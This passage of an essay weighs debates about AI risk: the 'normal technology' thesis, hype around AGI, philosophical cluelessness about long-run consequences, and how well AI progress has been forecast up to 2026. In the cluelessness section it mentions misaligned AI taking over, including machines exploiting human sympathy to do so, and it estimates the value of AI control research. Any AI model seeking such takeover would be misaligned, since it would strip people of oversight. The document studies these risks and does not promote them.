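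In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that governments choose policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. This cautious-sounding rule excludes any policy whose only benefit is to reduce the risk. The same rule would exclude buying a fire extinguisher, since it would be a waste of money if the house never burned. The reader who asked about uncertainty suggested also requiring that policies be helpful if the risk is high. Few measures would pass both tests, and those few might be inadequate if the risk is real.

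A better way out of the dilemma is to look for evidence about which world we are in. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor said they were working with the AI 2027 team on a statement of what both groups agree on. They also planned to turn their ranking of AI agents into a warning system that would show when agents became capable enough to transform a field.

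They have also made predictions that could fail. They expect the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. They also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, with machines building better machines. They had argued that researchers were nowhere near that, but METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic should make them less sure. The estimate does not affect their main claim that AI changes society when people put it to use, and that this happens slowly however fast the models improve.

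### Who gains from vagueness

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that much of the discussion is vague because vagueness attracts investment. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, but researchers disagree about what "general" means and about when to expect it. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but investors can keep funding a promise to transform civilisation at some unstated time because it cannot yet have disappointed them. OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, partly to pursue AGI. On this account, warnings of extinction also help attract investment, because they make the technology seem powerful and present its developers as responsible guardians.

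This argument has some merit, because a company that promises AGI can keep changing what it meant, while one that promises insulin has to produce insulin. But Belsunces Gonçalves's paper is theoretical and draws on selected statements by prominent people. It does not test whether vague promises raised more money than precise ones. One of its own examples is a very precise definition of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to count AGI as achieved when it could earn $100 billion in profits.

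The account also poorly fits some of the people it describes, such as Yudkowsky. He wants governments to shut down the development of advanced AI, which would ruin the companies he is supposedly helping to advertise. People who expect AI to be harmless have motives too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits to wanting the same. We can't determine who is right from either side's motives, but the paper does give investors and governments a good reason to ask exactly what a company is promising.

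### The bind over concreteness

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares devote a third of their book to a story about a fictional AI called Sable, and that the book's general arguments are vague. Critics could have called the book science fiction if it had contained only the story, but without the story they could have said that nobody had explained how the disaster would happen.

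Writers who avoid vagueness by describing a specific scenario face another problem, because readers mistake the scenario for a prediction. El Louadi, for example, wrote that AI 2027 and Yudkowsky and Soares's book both assert that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But AI 2027 has an ending in which people stay in charge.

Sceptics face the same difficulty. AI 2027 has pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, and considers their refusal a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such scenarios make sense only within the other side's way of thinking. They say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial society but futile to try to predict computers. That is a fair defence, and it also applies to Yudkowsky and Soares when they decline to say which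 weapon a superintelligence would use.

A warning can leave out details only if they don't affect the conclusion. A doctor can warn a smoker without saying which disease will come or when, because records show that smokers die younger, and the doctor could say what records would have shown the opposite. A warning about superintelligence can likewise leave out which weapon the machine would use, but it has to explain where the machine's goals would come from, because every story of this sort depends on that. If there is a 10% chance that training produces a superintelligence with hostile goals, then all the stories that begin with one have a combined probability of at most 10%, however many there are.

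Vagueness is also harder to excuse the more confident someone is. Saying that extinction is nearly certain takes a detailed argument that rules out all the ways people might survive, and saying that it is nearly impossible means ruling out all the ways they might not. Someone who thinks there is a serious chance has much less to rule out. S.K. remarks that even a 20% chance of genocide and an 80% chance of utopia would be a bad reason to build superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues argue against the claim that AI will kill everyone "with very high probability", and most of what they write could be true without making a 20% estimate unreasonable.

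## Whether unknown consequences leave any basis for choosing

Someone who knew exactly what a new law would do over the next thirty years would still know almost nothing about its effects over the next thousand. If the later effects matter as much as the earlier ones, even an excellent forecast covers only a small part of what is at stake. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. It can arise in decisions that have nothing to do with AI, whenever we have no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than the alternative's.

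### Lenman's invisible consequences

The philosopher James Lenman raised the problem in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a handout for an ethics course, sets out the core of his argument:

1. Acts that affect which people come to exist have enormous effects that nobody can trace, and so do the acts that lead up to them.
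2. Many of the most important acts, and a huge number of trivial ones, are of this kind.
3. So the consequences that people can foresee are a drop in the ocean.

Lenman concluded that consequentialism cannot tell anyone what to do, and so fails as a moral theory.

A trivial act could change who exists. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes when both people reach each later point on their way home, so they delay or hurry other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference almost certainly means a different sperm fertilises the egg. A different child grows up and has different descendants. What that child does in a lifetime will probably matter more than helping the old lady cross the road.

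One might hope that such effects fade, like ripples on a pond. But the number of people whose existence depends on the crossing grows with each generation. One might also hope that the good and bad effects cancel out. If each of $n$ independent effects is equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1, however, the total ends up on average about

$$\sqrt{2n/\pi}$$

away from zero. With 10,000 effects that is about 80, and the figure keeps growing as $n$ does.

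So Lenman is right that nobody can know which of two acts will turn out better. This is a problem for nearly everyone, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, replies that what matters doesn't depend on whether we can keep track of it. That may save consequentialism as an account of what matters, but we still need a way to choose what to do.

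### When ignorance cancels out

Greaves's answer is to compare acts by their expected value instead of their actual results. There may be some chain of events through which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But that story has an exact counterpart in which *not* helping her leads to the dictator, and nobody has any reason to find one more likely than the other. If each has probability $p$ and the dictator would do harm $D$, the two contribute

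$$pD - pD = 0$$

to the difference in expected value. What remains is the old lady's safe crossing, so helping her is better.

Lenman rejects this because it relies on a principle of indifference, under which people give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than another. As with Alexander's bloxors, the resulting probabilities can depend on how one divides the possibilities. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks some restricted version must be true, even if nobody has managed to state it yet. Doctors interpret medical trials by starting from roughly even probabilities and updating them, so anyone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, similarly argues that we cannot do without the principle in practical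 reasoning, even though we cannot defend it independently.

Greaves's reply is convincing in the old lady's case because the two stories mirror each other, so there is only one natural way to divide the possibilities. Few real choices have this symmetry.

### When the reasons do not match

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple." In a "complex" case, we have specific reasons to expect one act's unforeseen consequences to be systematically better than another's, other specific reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

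Her main example is donating money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. The charity evaluators she discusses counted the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population. The children may grow up to have children of their own, while parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. If the population grows, there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Emily Clough has raised a different worry, that health services funded from abroad may weaken the pressure on governments to provide good ones themselves.

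The arguments that the world is overpopulated rest on different reasons from the arguments that it is underpopulated. Greaves therefore denies that someone who finds the arguments inconclusive must give each side a 50% chance. Similarly, a detective with a fingerprint pointing to one suspect and a motive pointing to another doesn't have to think the two suspects equally likely to be guilty.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. A simple case can become complex. Anyone who thinks about the old lady for long enough may start to wonder whether kindness spreads, and then they have a specific reason on one side. But most of the accidental effects on who gets born would still have their counterparts.

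### Probabilities without an exact value

Imprecise probabilities are one way to represent a complex case. A person keeps every probability that the evidence does not rule out, instead of choosing one.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a donation of nets does 1 unit of direct good, and that its effect through population is either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. If $p$ is the probability of harm, the expected value of donating is

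$$1 + 10(1-p) - 10p = 11 - 20p.$$

Donating is better than not donating if $p$ is below 55%, and worse if $p$ is above it. A donor who thinks the evidence allows anything from 40% to 70% gets expected values from +3 to −3, so they cannot tell whether donating is better than not donating.

This is different from thinking the two options equally good. If they were equal, any small bonus to one would make it better. But adding an extra unit of direct good only changes the range to between +4 and −2, so we still can't tell which option is better.

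Under a rule that philosophers call maximality, an act is permissible unless some other act is better on every admissible probability, so the donor may either give or not. Under a stricter rule, an act is forbidden if another is better on even one admissible probability, so both giving and not giving are forbidden. On a third account, there is no fact about whether giving is permissible. Greaves thinks this account best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable, because the donor wants to follow the facts about what is permissible and cannot find any.

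She is not sure that the discomfort is justified. Choosing a degree, having children and raising taxes to pay for schools all have reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them, yet most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed. Perhaps donors should worry less, or perhaps their unease has another cause.

### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

The donor had a list of outcomes, but often people cannot write one. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe someone who chooses a career by considering pay, hours, prestige and social benefit, but leaves out something that turns out to matter. They call this limited awareness, and others call it unawareness. For example, someone who became a travel agent in 1985 may have thought carefully about the salary but never about online booking.

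The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni thinks unawareness is devastating for impartial altruists, who count everyone's welfare equally, however distant in space or time. Many members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, have this aim. DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also called *Cluelessness*, gives the argument roughly as follows:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
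2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect this ideal self to rank the first act higher, lower or equal.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is that coarse.
4. So we are never justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds.

The third premise needs the most support. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that even the outcomes we can name are too vague to evaluate. "Misaligned AI takes over" could mean a universe full of paperclips or one in which people keep 1% of the space within reach. Outcomes nobody has thought of are even harder to evaluate, because the ones we know about are not a random sample. People notice possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss. Someone who thinks campaigning for the welfare of digital minds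 is plainly good may later learn that misaligned machines could use human sympathy to take over. The campaigner should then expect other surprises, but it is very unclear how many there would be or whether they would favour the campaign.

DiGiovanni's worked example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. The table shows two of his estimates of the research's effect on the future. They differ only in the value given to a future shaped by benevolent humans.

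| Values that shape the future | Change in probability | Value, estimate A | Value, estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of rogue AI | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Those of benevolent humans | +1.0 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Those of malevolent humans | +0.1 point | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each change by the corresponding value and adding the results gives +0.0058 for estimate A and −0.0122 for estimate B, so the research is good under A and harmful under B.

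DiGiovanni says he made up the numbers deliberately, because nobody has a basis for more precise ones. But this means the example shows only that the sign could change, not that the evidence permits both estimates. In estimate B, a future shaped by benevolent humans is worth less than a third of one shaped by rogue AI. Someone who finds this unreasonable can reject the estimate. Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, don't think any reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which efforts to reduce AI risk do almost no good. DiGiovanni accepts that the third premise is not purely a matter of fact, since it depends on how much imprecision the facts justify.

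He does not think the argument applies to everyday goals. Someone who takes an aspirin for a headache understands roughly how it works and has seen it work before, so details they have missed are unlikely to change the verdict on whether to take it. He considers understanding too coarse when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in such details.

### Going with a best guess

The most common reply is that people have to choose anyway, so they should use their best guess. Soares argues that even someone uncomfortable naming a number would name one as well as they could with a gun to their head. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't create an impartial reason for the choice. For example, a traveller at an unmarked fork must go left or right but may have no reason to favour either road.

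There is also a more technical argument for best guesses. Suppose someone cannot compare $A$ with $B$, or $B$ with $A^+$, which is slightly better than $A$. They seem free to swap $A^+$ for $B$ and then $B$ for $A$, which leaves them worse off than when they started. DiGiovanni replies that the argument assumes each choice must ignore the choices before it. Someone who remembers having had $A^+$ can refuse the second swap.

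Defenders of best guesses also point out that forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, so perhaps our hunches about total consequences do too. Even a small advantage would be useful, since a guess that is right 51% of the time gains 2% of the stakes on average if the stakes are equal on both sides. But we can measure forecasters' accuracy only because we learn how events turned out. Nobody has ever found out whether an act improved the next thousand years, so the 51% would also be a guess.

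Using a best guess is therefore less of a problem than it seems in ordinary decisions, and more of a problem in very long-range ones. A donor should give if they pick 54% but not if they pick 56%, even though they could not defend choosing one figure over the other. Anyone who takes the reply seriously must also include every strange consideration they can think of, since they have promised to guess about all the consequences.

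### Ranking acts without a single number

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it attracted 76 essays. The three judges, one of whom was DiGiovanni, did not award the special prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds.

The winning essay, by Elliott Thornley, accepts imprecise probabilities but argues that they still rule some acts out. In a simple case of the kind Thornley has in mind, act $A$ is worth 10 if some theory is true and 0 if it is false, act $B$ is worth 0 if it is true and 10 if it is false, and act $C$ is worth 4 either way. Nobody has any idea how likely the theory is. Whatever its probability, either $A$ or $B$ has an expected value of at least 5, so $C$ is never the best act. Tossing a coin to choose between $A$ and $B$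 always has an expected value of exactly 5, so it is always better than $C$. If Thornley is right, an impartial altruist can still justifiably prefer one option to another.

This is an exception to DiGiovanni's conclusion, but it helps less in practice. One judge doubted that people can identify which real acts are never best. The judge also thought that an act has very weak support if it is best on only one admissible probability and may be terrible on another.

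Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed treating preference as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Suppose the bed-net donor's probability of harm runs from 30% to 60%. The expected value of donating then runs from +5 to −1, with a midpoint of 2 and a half-width of 3. Not donating is worth exactly 0, so the donor should prefer giving to degree 2/3, whereas maximality does not rank the two options. If the top of the probability range is 75%, the degree falls to about 0.11. The measure depends on the boundaries of these sets, and one judge objected that those boundaries are hopelessly fuzzy, according to Aldred and Tremlett.

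### Learning more first

Research can help if it narrows the range enough. If the donor learns that the probability of harm is between 40% and 50%, the expected value of giving is between +1 and +3, and the donor should give. If research narrows the range only to between 45% and 65%, the expected value is between −2 and +2, and the donor still doesn't know whether to give, despite the time spent.

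Research also has consequences. For example, a study of whether a weapon is possible may help somebody build it. DiGiovanni adds that even if further thought were certain to reveal an act better than doing nothing, that act might not be comparable with what the thinker would otherwise have done. Then there would be no impartial reason to do the thinking. He accepts that much better evidence and theories might one day make some acts comparable, but thinks both would be very hard to get.

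DiGiovanni's objection counts against the claim that research is always impartially justified, but not against the more modest hope of finding out where our ignorance is worst. Steele and Stefánsson observe that people learn to recognize when they are more or less likely to have limited awareness. An experienced builder cannot list everything that might go wrong in an old house, but expects more surprises there than in a new one and sets aside more money. DiGiovanni himself suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where newly discovered considerations have often overturned earlier views, to see which methods work best.

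### Effects that last

Another reply is that some effects persist predictably. If machines or governments are about to lock in one set of values, changing which set they lock in could matter for as long as the lock-in lasts. The agent would not need to predict every later effect.

Persistence makes an effect larger, whether the effect is good or bad. The agent still has to know which state would be better and whether the act makes it more likely. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, research on AI control reduces the chance of a future shaped by rogue AI by 0.2 percentage points. If all of that probability goes to a future shaped by benevolent humans, the net effect is +0.0010. If four-fifths of it goes to other outcomes, such as the aftermath of a terrible war, the net effect is −0.0003. Someone who relies on persistence must therefore forecast side effects as well as the intended effect,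 and rank futures they can describe only in outline.

### Acting on the consequences one can see

Perhaps people should set aside the effects they are clueless about and act on the rest, an approach philosophers call bracketing. The donor knows that a net may save a child but has no idea about the effects in the year 3000, so the donor should decide based on the child. One entry in the competition, which shared second place with Vinding's, defends a version that starts from individuals. On this version, if an act would leave some person worse off and we can't tell how anyone else would fare, that person's complaint should count.

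The result depends on how one groups the effects. One child clearly gains when effects are grouped by person. Grouping them by decade adds the child's gain to effects on schools, wages and politics, and the donor may not know whether the total rises. Starting from individuals avoids some of this arbitrariness, and it has a good rationale, since welfare always belongs to somebody. But one judge pointed out that the donation also seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so this approach may not give a clear verdict either.

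DiGiovanni thinks impartial altruists who accept bracketing should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. That is a big sacrifice for people whose main reason for reducing a risk was the enormous number of future lives at stake.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* discusses a blunter proposal, which is to assume that DiGiovanni is wrong because, if he is right, it makes no difference what anyone does. But his conclusion concerns only impartial reasons. Even without those, honesty, compassion and promises would still matter, so people would still have good reason not to lie to a friend.

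### Which plans the problem affects most

Cluelessness does not favour doing nothing, because leaving AI developers alone has consequences for the year 3000, just as stopping them does. If DiGiovanni is right, neither people who want to pause AI nor people who want to press ahead can justify their position by its total consequences. Bostrom's point that nobody can steer without foresight would then apply to both groups.

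Most plans have narrower aims, such as reducing citizens' chance of dying in a catastrophe during the next twenty years. Even so, a government's estimates may be too imprecise to guide its choice. In the earlier example, early action might either reduce the risk or add to it, and was worthwhile only if the chance of helping was above 75%. A government that can say only that the chance is between 60% and 85% cannot yet tell whether to act. But it can try a rule on a few companies, watch what they do and revise its estimate.

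The length of a plan matters less than how narrow its goal is and whether its planners have similar cases to study. Engineers who bury nuclear waste want to keep it out of the groundwater for thousands of years, but that goal is narrow, and they can study rocks that have hardly changed for millions of years. A plan to improve the values of whoever eventually settles other star systems has a far broader goal, and its planners have no similar cases to study and will never see the results.

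## How well AI and its effects have been forecast so far

Writers on every side of this dispute make assumptions about how well people can forecast AI. Cowen thinks nobody has been good at predicting the long-run effects of radical new technologies. Häggström points out that economists routinely forecast growth, which depends on new technology. Enough AI forecasts have now reached their target dates to test such assumptions, at least for machines short of superintelligence.

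### The 2022 tournament and the panel that followed

The 2022 tournament that produced the estimates of extinction risk mentioned earlier also asked about events that would come much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with very good records in earlier forecasting contests. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that events have settled so far. Four of them were about how well AI would do at tests:

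| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four questions had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have made the combined result about a one in 32,000 event:

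$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023 \approx 0.00003.$$

But the four forecasts weren't independent. Anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would get all of them wrong, so the errors look more like one large mistake than four separate ones.

The experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about two other technologies, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the mistake. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

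Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual experts and superforecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, and neither did the median of everyone's forecasts. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which suits such a rule, but the rule can't predict when a trend will break.

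In 2025 the Institute began monthly surveys of a panel of experts and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. On 1 September 2026 the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch agreed that such a result "might not be for a while". A week later OpenAI announced that it had solved the one on the equations of fluid flow, as Gasarch (2026) recounts in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*.

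An early success doesn't refute a forecast of 60% by 2040. But if the chance had been the same in each of the 15 years, it would have been

$$1 - 0.4^{1/15} \approx 0.06,$$

or 6% a year, and people who expected AI to keep improving should have put the first year below the average. So the result was probably a surprise to most of the panel too.

The panel's shorter-term forecasts also look too low. When one survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

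### Surveys of AI researchers

Since the early 2010s, researchers have asked AI specialists when machines will be able to do more or less everything people can. The researchers call this "high-level machine intelligence" and define it slightly differently from survey to survey. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report an early survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers a 2016 survey, which 21% of those invited answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023.

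| When | Who answered | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Experts on AI | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 authors of machine learning papers | About 2061 |
| 2019 | AI and machine learning researchers | 2060 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | 2060 |
| 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | 2047 |

The forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years in one year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. But the researchers surveyed already knew the field well, and one product shouldn't have moved a well-founded estimate so far.

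Another reason to distrust these dates is that the 2023 survey produced a much later one for machines being able to do every *occupation*. The date for a 50% chance of that was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. The two dates ought to be close, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job.

Nobody can check the main forecast yet, but some of the smaller ones can be checked. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, but ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022.

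Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 for superintelligent machines looks better than it did for most of this period. He was right that they would not arrive before 2005, and four years remain until 2030. The AI 2027 forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In spring 2026, however, the median expert on the Institute's panel gave 2050 for AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all desk work, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. If Vinge turns out to be right, that won't be strong evidence of skill, because many people have guessed dates and one of them was likely to be close. Good expected a superintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong.

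### The pace since 2025

The best AI score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert reasoning in many subjects, was 8% when Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%, and Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 a year later.

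METR's time horizon is the length of task, again in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that the figure doubles every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 it had doubled about every seven months. The difference matters a great deal to anyone extrapolating. Over a year, the old rate multiplies the time horizon by

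$$2^{12/7} \approx 3.3,$$

and the new rate by $2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$. After two years, a forecaster who used the old rate would be too low by a factor of more than nine.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. A model released in February reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she raised her forecast to over 100. It is unclear which forecast was better. METR measured 27 hours in November, which is close to her first forecast, but it had changed the tasks because models were solving most of the old ones. The estimate for the February model was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

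METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single estimate in it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally makes them all look better or worse than they are, but doesn't change how fast they appear to improve.

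AI may not be improving as fast at work that is hard to check as at work that is easy to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the benchmarks have badly misled forecasters. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At 80% reliability, extrapolations from METR's figures gave task lengths 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because real research is messier than a benchmark. But someone who used the benchmark to predict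 how much work a company could hand over to AI would have overestimated it by a very large factor.

### Forecasting what AI does to the world

Have people been better at forecasting what AI can do than what follows from it? The most direct evidence comes from a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025, with 421 respondents. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

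| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
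| Americans naming computers or technological change as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except the one for Cybench. The forecasts of AI's consequences were too low in one case and too high in another. The forecasters expected about half the revenue that the companies earned, and more than three times as much public concern as there was.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months out of date. The right figure was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the right figure, the fastest growth that respondents commonly assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion.

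The comparison also favours the benchmarks because a test score can't go above 100%, which limits how wrong a forecaster can be if they know scores are rising quickly. Revenue has no such ceiling. Similar benchmarks surprised the participants in the 2022 tournament, who were forecasting further ahead, and AI 2027 came quite close on revenue. Capability seems easier to forecast over a single year when there is a recent trend to extend, but it is hard to conclude more from so few cases.

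The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' ability to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025. Respondents gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. That alone doesn't make the forecast wrong. But many respondents had explained their forecasts by saying that models wouldn't give novices meaningful help, and they were wrong about that.

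Effects on the wider economy have been modest so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. These figures don't yet support Cowen's forecast of an extra half a percentage point of growth a year over Jones's much higher one, or the reverse, since both depend on what happens once AI has spread. They are evidence against the expectation that AI with 2026's test scores would already have transformed the economy.

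The gap exists partly because AI speeds up some steps of a job but not others. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and persuade customers to use it. Forecasts about jobs can fail for the same reason. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Ten years later, hospitals still train radiologists, whose job has always included more than reading scans.

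The Institute's panel has nevertheless raised its forecast of AI's overall importance, which it rates on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expert's forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster's rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Older technology forecasts

Forecasts from before the current AI boom suggest that accuracy depends as much on the field as on the forecaster. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that about 80% of their forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Computers had been getting cheaper and faster at a steady rate, and that trend continued.

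That is encouraging for forecasts of AI, which also has steady trends. But Kahn and Wiener were forecasting inventions, and a list of inventions omits most of their effects on people. Someone in 1967 who correctly expected cheap home computers would still have had to predict online shopping and its effect on high-street shops.

### The mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settled 372 open problems, mostly in mathematics and theoretical computer science. They are an unusual test of whether people can predict results without predicting the methods, because experts had had opinions about many of the answers for decades without knowing how to prove them.

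The best-known result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture concerns problems in which many constraints must hold at once. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains that such problems can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is enough. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years and never doubted it, though many of her colleagues did. She was right about the answer, but the proof uses a code unlike the ones experts had been working with. Moshkovitz called it a "completely new bizarre code" (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026), and she still thinks there may be a more natural proof.

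Something similar happened with the problem of finding how many colours it takes to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 a mathematician used a network of 1,581 points to show that four colours are not enough. Gasarch (2026) admits in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that when he heard OpenAI had ruled out five as well, he wrongly assumed it had searched for a bigger network. The proof takes an entirely different approach.

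Experts' opinions about the answers themselves have a mixed record:

| Question | What most experts expected | What AI proved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Opinions differed | Yes |
| Does randomness help a computer with very little memory? | No | No |
| Can a quantum computer be vastly faster at yes-or-no questions about random data? | No | No |
| Can a computer find three numbers in a list that add up to zero much faster than the textbook method does? | No | Yes, slightly |
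| Can it find all the shortest routes in a network much faster? | No | Yes, slightly |
| Can a quantum computer carry out any operation quickly, given the right table of yes-or-no answers? | No | Yes |

The question about random data concerned a conjecture that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made with Andris Ambainis in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) celebrates having been right. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), he recalls colleagues who were extremely sure that the time to multiply two large $n \times n$ grids of numbers grows roughly as $n^2$, but in November OpenAI proved that the correct exponent is 9/4.

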